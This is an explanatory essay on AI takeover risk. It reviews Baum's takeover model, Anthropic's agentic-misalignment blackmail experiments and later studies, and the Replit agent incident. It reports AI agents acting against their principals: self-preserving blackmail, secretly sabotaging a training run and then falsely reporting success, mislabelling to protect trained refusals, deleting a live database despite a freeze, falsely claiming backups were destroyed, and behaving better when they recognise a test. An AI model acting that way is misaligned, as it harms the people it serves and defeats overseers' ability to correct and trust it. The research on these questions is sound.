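The University of Bath (2024) made a much broader claim, opening its press release by saying that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat. The university called them "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and said developers could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", although people might still misuse them.

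Tayyar Madabushi explained the reasoning in a blog post for policymakers, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He argued that a model that works by in-context learning lacks autonomy, because it needs clear instructions or examples for all but the most obvious tasks. The fear of an existential threat, he wrote, had been about models that acquire skills autonomously. He thought policymakers should worry about fake news instead. He allowed that "a completely different technology" might be dangerous one day, but he saw no sign of one.

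Gurevych, who led the study, made a narrower claim in TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024): "Our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all." She said the team had found no evidence that the complex thinking skills people associate with particular threats were emerging, and had shown that developers can control what models learn quite well. These findings concern one route to danger in one set of models, and the "(yet)" in the university's headline leaves open whether later models could develop such skills.

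Bath's headline follows from her statement only if later models resemble the ones in the study. Tayyar Madabushi expected larger models to write better and follow instructions better, and the university thought it highly unlikely that they would gain complex reasoning skills. This might have been right if developers had only made models larger, but the following month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained specifically to reason. The study tested whether abilities emerge without deliberate training. It could not rule out that developers would train models to have those abilities, and a model that can find security flaws is equally good at it whether or not its developers intended it to be.

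Tayyar Madabushi has since narrowed the claim. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial and colleagues argue that language models extend patterns from their training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns are relevant. They reject the parrot label because a model can interpret the invented phrase "winking at pringles" in new sentences if a prompt defines it as indulging in frivolity, which the model could not do by repeating what it had read. They also reject the idea that models reason as people do, partly because children of 9 to 11 in a 2023 test could pinpoint a social blunder twice as often as the best models. But they say their argument does not extend to agents or to models with tools, because feedback and added software "can materially alter model capability". Most of the systems that companies now sell for doing work are agents or models with tools.

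The argument also depends on the assumption that needing instructions makes a model controllable. But a system that readily picks up tasks from any text it receives, whoever wrote it, may pick one up from a fraudster, as in the example of the invoice with a false change of bank details. A person who wants to do harm can also give very explicit instructions.

The study did not examine what happens when people hand over control. The models answered test questions, and their answers affected only their scores. On this point, Tayyar Madabushi's findings support caution. He warned that people who rely on language models for complex tasks without clear instructions are likely to get errors, and Bonial and colleagues recommend keeping a human involved in high-impact decisions. If a model can't reason, that is a strong reason not to let it run a hospital's drug supply, but calling it "safe" because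 of the same finding could encourage someone to do so.

### Mathematical proofs as evidence of reasoning

The strongest evidence against Bath's prediction about reasoning has since come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and failed on more than nine in ten, but a typical result took only about three hours of the computing available to paying ChatGPT customers. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost every result came from one agent working from one prompt.

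On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several checking programs, and it passed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the search from there, and that he says Claude supplied a key idea near the end.

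The models can't have recalled these proofs from memory, because nobody had written them before. They may have extended patterns from the mathematics they had learned from, as Bonial and colleagues could still argue. But if extending patterns can settle hundreds of open problems, calling an ability "extrapolation" no longer tells us much about its limits.

The results were also hard to predict. Williams reports that professional-level forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI would help solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which Claude could not prove the hypothesis but found a different new result, an "unintended byproduct" of the request, and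 offered to write it up as a paper. Tayyar Madabushi had dismissed the fear that a model would "do something completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". Claude's result was unexpected and innovative, but harmless.

Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who works on black holes, doubts that proofs are a sign of general intelligence. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he argues that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts. Niels Abel proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois explained why by relating the question to symmetry, and his theory transformed algebra. Klainerman sees no evidence that AI can do what Galois did. AI learns by getting closer to an objective that people have set, and he asks what objective would have led a machine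 to discover calculus or evolution.

He may be right about science, but a catastrophe would not require a discovery like calculus. People have done terrible damage with ideas already in textbooks, and a system that is only very good at applying known methods could do the same.

A better reason for doubt is that proving a theorem doesn't involve an opponent who adapts. A proposed proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check it. As Williams puts it, we may live in a world where models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. METR's recent results support this view, since models did much worse on judgment tasks than on programming. So the results in mathematics show that language models can reason their way through long, difficult problems, but not that they could outmanoeuvre people.

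### Baum's two scenarios

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) defines a takeover catastrophe as one in which AI systems gain control of the world, so that people can no longer shut them down, and then use that control in a way that causes something like human extinction or mass suffering. The systems need not intend the harm. For example, an AI that maximises economic production might automate everything and leave most people to starve.

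Baum describes two ways this could happen, as illustrations, not predictions. In the rapid scenario, a single system quickly becomes far more capable, perhaps by improving its own code or seizing computing power, and defeats anyone who tries to stop it. In his deliberately odd version for a language model, the model seeks to get better at choosing the next token, takes over the world to get more resources for this, and turns the planet into a giant factory for predicting text.

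In the gradual scenario, humans lose control without having to be defeated. Companies use language models to automate more and more jobs, including managing industrial, military and infrastructure systems. At first this brings large profits. The economy then comes to depend on the models so heavily that removing them would cause failures and suffering, and people leave them in place. Eventually people lose oversight, the models behave more and more erratically, and humans can no longer get the resources they need to live.

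Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call stories like the rapid scenario a fantasy. The gradual scenario starts with the delegation of authority that they criticize and extends it much further.

### Seven characteristics and a formula

Baum listed seven characteristics that a system might need to take over, drawing on earlier writing about AI takeover, mainly Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He labelled them C1 to C7 and compared each with published research on language models.

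| Characteristic | What it means | Baum's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Intelligence amplification | The system increases its own abilities | Possible in narrow areas such as coding puzzles, but human-run research drove progress |
| C2 Strategizing | It plans toward distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor even at basic planning |
| C3 Social manipulation | It gets people to help it, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, with a habit of stating falsehoods |
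| C4 Hacking | It breaks into computers to pursue its own goals | Useful to human hackers, but apparently unable to run an operation alone |
| C5 Technology research | It develops technology that gives it power over people | A tool for human scientists |
| C6 Economic productivity | It earns resources or makes human labour unnecessary | Some promise, with unreliable output and loss-making developers |
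| C7 Dangerous goals | It pursues goals that would lead to a takeover catastrophe | Unresolved |

He combined them in a formula:

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular system or group of systems. P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, and the brackets show that it depends on C1 to C6. P_K is the probability that a system with that ability would take over and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals, C7. As a made-up example, if a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to take over, and a 1 in 2 chance of taking over and causing a catastrophe if it can, then R is 1 in 2,000. Baum gave no numbers because he thought nobody knew enough to justify them.

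The first six characteristics reinforce one another, so one cannot multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. A system can hack by manipulating an employee into revealing a password, and it can buy computing power with money it earns. Baum also warned that the list might be incomplete and that some items might be unnecessary, although he found takeover hard to imagine without a good deal of strategizing.

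The formula suits the rapid scenario better than the gradual one. Bostrom's list describes what a single system would need to take control from people who want to keep it. In the gradual scenario, people give control away, and a system mainly has to be useful enough that they keep doing so. The formula has no term for how willing people are to give up control, so a low P_T is much less reassuring about the gradual scenario than about the rapid one.

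### Baum's conclusions for current and future models

Language models in 2024 had some capability under each of C1 to C6, so Baum thought concern about takeover was "superficially reasonable". On closer inspection he found large gaps, the worst in strategizing. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum treated the best-known evidence of manipulation as an anecdote. OpenAI had reported in 2023 that a model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

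He concluded that the models of 2024 had a low, "perhaps very low", probability of being able to take over. He would not call it zero, because researchers might have missed some ability, nobody knows exactly what a takeover would require, and a deceptive model might hide what it can do.

Baum's discussion of goals is less convincing. He reasoned that a language model's goal is to identify the best next token, that more resources would help, and that nothing about this goal requires human beings. On the other hand, a program that only finds patterns in text might not know that there is a world to take over, in which case, he noted, it probably couldn't do so. But in the first half of this argument, he confuses what training rewards with what the trained system pursues. Training a network to predict text makes it good at predicting, but doesn't necessarily make it seek more computing resources.

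Baum reached a different conclusion about larger future models, giving the risk from them a "nontrivial" probability. Experts disagreed about whether the methods behind language models could produce general intelligence, and existing models had already surprised their makers. Baum expected the risk to stay low, but he did not think anyone should rely on one expert's opinion, including his own. He also thought a language model might be most dangerous as part of a larger system in which other software did the planning, which language models did badly.

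So he recommended that governments focus on other problems with the models of the day and watch for growth in the characteristics on his list. If governments saw significant change, they might need much stronger measures, such as halting research until the danger had passed.

### The seven characteristics in 2026

Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned if language models themselves were doing most of the leading research on language models. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably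 accounts for most of the speed-up, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

If the old pace of research was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for most of the increase, then AI adds between 0.5 and 1, or between a quarter and a half of present progress. That is a big change from 2024, but still short of the point Baum described. Outsiders can't examine the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

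Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold, applying further rules once AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. She adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is an important condition.

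A year earlier, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, had argued that nobody had ever observed sustained self-improvement by an AI system. Part of his evidence was that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the test's maximum of 100. His claim that progress showed no sign of speeding itself up is also out of date, given METR's estimate. He is still right that no system has improved itself without human direction. Klainerman makes the same point by comparison with biology, where chemists have produced many of the components of life but cannot assemble a cell that sustains itself. People at Anthropic still set the objectives and pay for the computers. A rapid takeover would require a system that no longer needed them to, but a gradual one would not.

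AI persuasion has advanced further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for hours and earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

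The AI systems' advantage seems to come from producing more information, faster. When the experimenters held one system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This is little comfort, because nobody outside a laboratory has to impose such a limit. The experiments also leave much of Baum's C3 untested, because persuading a stranger to give to charity is easier than persuading a security officer to break the rules, and because the researchers, not the AI, chose the goal.

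Baum thought language models could help a human attacker hack but doubted they could run an attack alone. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into another company's systems during a test. The mathematical results also go far beyond the work of a scientist's assistant. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the technology research Baum had in mind was on technology such as weapons and surveillance. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find some.

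The economic evidence is mixed. Baum doubted that the developers had a viable business, but investors have since shown that they believe in it. Newsroom America relayed a description of Anthropic's share sale as a "blockbuster". Share prices, however, aren't evidence that the models can replace workers. No model met the standard for an employee in tests at Epoch AI's own office, and nothing measured so far is close to an economy that doesn't need people.

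Strategizing is harder to judge, and for Baum it mattered most. The planning failures he cited are out of date, since agents now finish some programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. However, hardly any of those tasks involve an opponent, and models are weaker where success is hard to define. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist sceptical of rapid change from AI, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Nobody has shown that a model can keep up a plan for months against people who know about the plan and are trying to stop it. As for dangerous goals, models have chosen harmful actions in laboratory experiments, but none of those experiments revealed a settled aim of ruling the world.

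Several of the warning signs on Baum's list have therefore appeared. AI persuades people better than experts do in text, has carried out an attack without a human directing each step, and speeds up the research that produces its successors. It still lacks the ability to pursue a long-term strategy against resistance, improve itself without people, develop technology for gaining physical power, or keep an economy running alone. These gaps are a serious objection to expecting a sudden takeover. But Baum advised concentrating on other problems because all the main abilities were far off, and by his own method that advice no longer holds. His paper now supports caution more than scepticism, even though he shared many of the sceptics' doubts.

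### How much researchers disagree

Baum advised against polling experts to settle how likely a takeover is, because there may be no one with expert knowledge of the question. The answers in polls agree little, which gives his view some support.

The largest survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an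 outcome as bad as extinction.

These answers are about any future AI, not language models in particular, and researchers gave them before most of the developments of the past three years. The answers also depend a great deal on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, but people who come to such an event are presumably more worried than most.

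In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 study, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, compares the answers of 241 language models with those of researchers who were asked the same question. The models' answers clustered around 10 percent, while the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Overall, the researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones but did not give higher figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher ones. The typical answer rose from 7.0 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive. Asked for the most likely cause of such a disaster, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88 percent of their answers.

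Kauk warns that the models are probably echoing their training data, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters or experts. He adds that people who ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is may mistake its answer for a consensus that human experts have never reached.

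## An experiment that gave language models a company's email

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that ran language models as agents inside fictional companies and gave them opportunities to harm the people they worked for. Many of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. People worried about AI took this as a warning, while sceptics answered that the models had only continued a story in which a threatened machine becomes hostile. Later evidence suggests the sceptics were largely right about the cause, but that doesn't settle whether the behaviour is dangerous.

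### The company and the pressures

In the main scenario, the researchers told each model that it was Alex, an AI in charge of email at a company called Summit Bridge, with the goal of serving American interests. Alex could read the inbox and send messages without asking anyone. The inbox held routine mail, but some messages showed that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, was going to wipe Alex at five o'clock that afternoon and install a different system. Others revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

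The instructions didn't mention blackmail, but many models connected the two facts and generated a command to send Kyle a threat, such as "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Kyle was fictional, so nobody received the threats.

The model was under pressure from the threat of replacement and from a conflict of goals, since the company was giving up the American focus that Alex was supposed to serve. The researchers also tested these pressures separately. In one version, they said the replacement would have the same goal as Alex, which removed the conflict but kept the threat. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) explains that either pressure could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone. In a parallel scenario about leaking company secrets, only one model leaked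 anything without pressure, in 1 percent of its runs.

### How often the models did harm

The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. These are some of the blackmail rates when both pressures applied:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
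| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted scenario) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted scenario) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted scenario) |

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the first five figures and calls DeepSeek-R1's the lowest, but those in the bottom three rows are far lower. The researchers had to adapt the scenario for the models in those three rows, partly because o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original. The comparison is therefore rough, but the behaviour was clearly not universal.

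In the most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called this set-up "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy a model that way.

The blackmail did not come from a failure to recognise that it was wrong. One sample of a model's written reasoning describes using the affair as "an ethical gray area" and then puts the goal of serving American interests first. The researchers also added explicit rules to the instructions, including one against using personal information as leverage. This made harmful behaviour less common but did not stop it.

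### A threatened AI as a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already explained why a language model might behave like this. Given text that describes a helpful assistant, a base model is likely to continue with what a helpful assistant would write. If the text describes an AI whose owners are about to switch it off, the model can draw on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and their many imitations in its training data. It then writes what a character who wants to survive would say, and it need not want anything itself to do so.

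They illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot might name a pencil. If the software lets the user regenerate that reply, the chatbot may name a candle instead, because the model never chose an object and only produced answers that fitted the earlier ones. Similarly, they argue, a chatbot that makes threats has no settled character, only a range of characters that would fit the text so far.

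Their account was mainly about base models, and they said it was unclear how well it would apply after further training. Later versions, including the one used in the post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, treat the assistant as one character that developers have trained the model to play most of the time. The model can slip out of this character, especially in situations the training did not cover.

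Anthropic's researchers now think this is what happened at Summit Bridge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 behave well consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That training did not carry over well when the same model got an inbox and the ability to send email. The model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its original training text suggested an AI would do next.

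They tested this in two ways. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, they changed the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was called Claude, though it still misbehaved often. They also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced harmful behaviour even though the stories were not about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents describing Claude's intended character, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

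This strongly supports the sceptics' explanation, and it comes from the company that raised the alarm. If new fiction can remove most of the blackmail, old fiction probably contributed a lot to it. Anthropic has publicly blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*.

### If the email is sent

If Kyle were a real person who received this email, he would have to decide whether to cancel the replacement or let his wife find out about the affair. If the company's AI supplier told him that the model was only imitating blackmailers from its training data, the threat would still be just as credible, because the same imitation could produce an email to his wife.

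Shanahan and his co-authors found it "somewhat reassuring" that chatbots have no instinct for survival, but warned against taking much comfort from that. If an agent can use email or a bank account, its actions have real effects even when it is role-playing. A person tricked into sending money to a fraudster's account still loses the money, even if the agent was only playing a part. They thought an agent playing a character who wants to survive could do at least as much harm as a threatened human.

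So imitation makes no difference to the victim, but it matters more to someone trying to predict what an agent will do. A person who resorts to blackmail under threat may well act ruthlessly under other threats, whereas a model that plays a blackmailer because the text resembles a thriller may be harmless when the text resembles a tax return. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare the model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is no evidence of how he behaves at home.

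The comparison is fair as far as prediction goes. But actors know when the play is over and work with harmless props, while an agent's command to send an email works the same way whether the surrounding text is fiction or a company's actual correspondence. A company also can't guarantee that its correspondence will never resemble a thriller, since companies replace software and some executives have affairs. An outsider could also write to the agent and add whatever the plot lacks.

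The blackmail took little skill, since all the facts were in the inbox and one short email was enough. The experiment therefore supports the premise that a system can do harm without understanding, but only for harm this simple. It provides almost no evidence that a model imitating a rogue AI could carry out the long, difficult plans that succeed in films because a scriptwriter decides they will. It also provides little evidence about the "dangerous goals" on Seth Baum's list, because something that disappears when the prompt changes hardly counts as a goal.

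### Contrived scenarios and loose language

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers lived with their chimpanzees, wrote down the most impressive signs and found meaning in them. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Nim's trainers had been prompting him without noticing, and his longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".

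They make several criticisms that apply to the blackmail study. The scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put heavy pressure on the model, as the study's own supplementary material acknowledged, so it resembles the trainers' prompting of Nim. They object to the claim that models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", because it describes a machine that can play any number of characters as if it had one set of intentions. They also suspect that the results seem threatening partly because of the alarming cover stories. If a model wavered between recommending two desserts after contradictory instructions, nobody would call it a threat to humanity, though the test might have the same structure.

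Anthropic's researchers had conceded much of this from the start. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real workplaces offer more options. One of them later replied to critics that the study was a stress test and an existence proof, intended to show that a model can do something plainly harmful without being told to, despite training meant to prevent it. On this view, the role-play explanation doesn't excuse the result, because a well-trained model should refuse to blackmail people even in a far-fetched situation.

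The study shows that language models can attempt blackmail without being asked to. One such email would have been enough to show this, and the study found hundreds. The versions without pressure also partly answer the complaint about weak controls, because they show that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour. They don't show that a desire to survive caused it, so the criticism of the language still stands. *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the phenomenon is real because models from different companies behaved similarly. Their similarity does support that, but models would also behave similarly if they had learned from the same science fiction.

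How often agents would blackmail people in ordinary use is a different question. The answer has roughly this form:

P(blackmail in use) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail, given the situation)

The experiment measured only the last factor, in a situation designed to make it large. Suppose, for illustration, that one email agent in 100,000 met such a situation each year and that 96 percent of those resorted to blackmail. A million agents would then produce about ten cases a year. If the situation were a thousand times rarer, they would produce about one case a century. The study provides no evidence about which of these rates is more realistic.

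Even the last factor can vary greatly with the wording. One critic rewrote the emails to make the company more believable and ran Claude Opus 4 on them 30 times. The model attempted blackmail only once, but in about half of the runs it tried to prevent its replacement by other means, such as telling colleagues about the affair. The critic then deleted the instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the model made no attempt to preserve itself in ten further runs. The same deletion did not prevent blackmail in the original scenario.

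This result shows that a headline rate such as 96 percent depends partly on the prompt. But the passage sounds like something a manager might write to encourage initiative, and a company that used it could make its agent behave very differently without realising it.

### How the models of 2026 behave

Newer models do much better on the original tests. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has a perfect score. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on four models, 48 runs in all. The models refused in every run except some blackmail runs, where the reply reached its length limit partway through a refusal. The paper concludes that further tests will need harder, less widely known scenarios.

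Some of the improvement came from training on close copies of the test, which is a poor way to fix the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the behaviour would be wrong, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The team got the same result with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. That suggests the training taught something more general than how to pass the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it behaved worse than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

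New scenarios still produce harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios to search for failures in 14 recent models, and described four kinds.

| What the model did | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly altered a training run it had objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | None in 20 runs, for ten models |
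| Changed company records to hide a founder's fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | None in 20, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Sent confidential safety information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | None in 20, for six models |
| Deliberately mislabelled another model's behaviour | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% of 90 replies | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% of 90 |

In the first scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working for an AI laboratory that planned to remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini had objected, but the team had overruled it. In one run it replaced a file so that the procedure would do nothing, then reported that the job had finished successfully. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked precise questions.

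These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers adjusted each scenario while testing it on a few of them. Twenty runs are also too few to show that a behaviour is absent. A model that showed the behaviour in one run in ten on average would still have a 12 percent chance of never showing it in 20 runs.

The mislabelling experiment has better controls. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and the grades can then shape training. In this experiment, the model being tested read records of Claude refusing an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance, and had to label them as compliant or non-compliant. The right answer was always non-compliant. The experiment compared prompts that differed only in the stated consequence of the labels. When the prompt said that records labelled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage such refusals in future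 models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 percent of its replies. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would have that effect, the figure was 3 percent.

A story about a villainous AI explains this result less well than it explains the blackmail. The Claude models seem to have given inaccurate answers to protect the kind of refusal Anthropic had trained them to make. If so, the training meant to make them behave well contributed to a new kind of failure. Telling them more firmly what counted as compliance helped a good deal. Many then declined to give a label at all, which the researchers considered acceptable.

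### Whether the models recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a perfect score will make it look safer than it is. In the original study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This suggests that recognising a test makes the model behave better, but the difference might have another cause, since the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached.

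Lynch and colleagues report that, in later experiments, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents recognising a test. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent, so recognising the test seems to be part of why it had not blackmailed anyone before. It still refrained from blackmail in most runs, which suggests that the training worked too, unless the suppression was incomplete.

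The latest models may be more sensitive to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it measures cheating on one task, not blackmail.

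Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, found that recognising a test had influenced a substantial choice in 43 percent of the records examined, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company didn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. They didn't necessarily improve. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that it might be in a test, but it secretly altered the training run about as often in those cases as in the others.

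Summerfield and colleagues would object to the phrase "knows it is being tested". They point out that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Their warning about language is sensible, but a test is misleading if the model behaves differently in it than in ordinary use, whatever the model knows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because the model recognised tests so often.

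Specialists with access to the models disagree about how much of the recent improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute examined why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test, but could not agree whether the cause was better training or the models recognizing the test.

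A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Someone had left the connection open, and the models broke into other organisations' real computer systems.

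## Coding agents with access to live computer systems

Companies connect coding agents to live computer systems so that the agents can repair the software there. In July 2025 a coding agent sold by the company Replit mistakenly deleted a customer's live database, which its permissions allowed it to do. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody wanted either result, but the break-in took days of skilled work rather than just a mistake.

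### The deletion at Replit

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language and the company's agent writes the code, a practice programmers call "vibe coding". Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, tried the agent in July 2025. It used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology site The Stack.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Jason Lemkin's posts day by day. On July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had spent over $600 beyond his subscription in three and a half days and didn't mind. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs by inventing data and reports, and he then found that it had deleted his database.

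Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. By SaaStr's account, he had repeated this many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent searched the database, got empty results, and then ran commands that wiped it. The database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

Replit's apps used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it, so it did not have to bypass any safeguard. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases. The freeze existed only as instructions in the agent's prompt. Such instructions make a forbidden command less likely, but if the model generates one anyway, the software still runs it. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke the new freeze seconds later.

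When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and blamed panic (Fortune, 2025). It also wrongly stated that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Lemkin could not get the data back. He recovered the data using Replit's rollback feature.

Emily Bender's description of language models fits the apology well, because remorse is a likely continuation of an angry customer's question, whatever caused the deletion. The same model also generated the false statement about backups, so there is little reason to believe that it "panicked". The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

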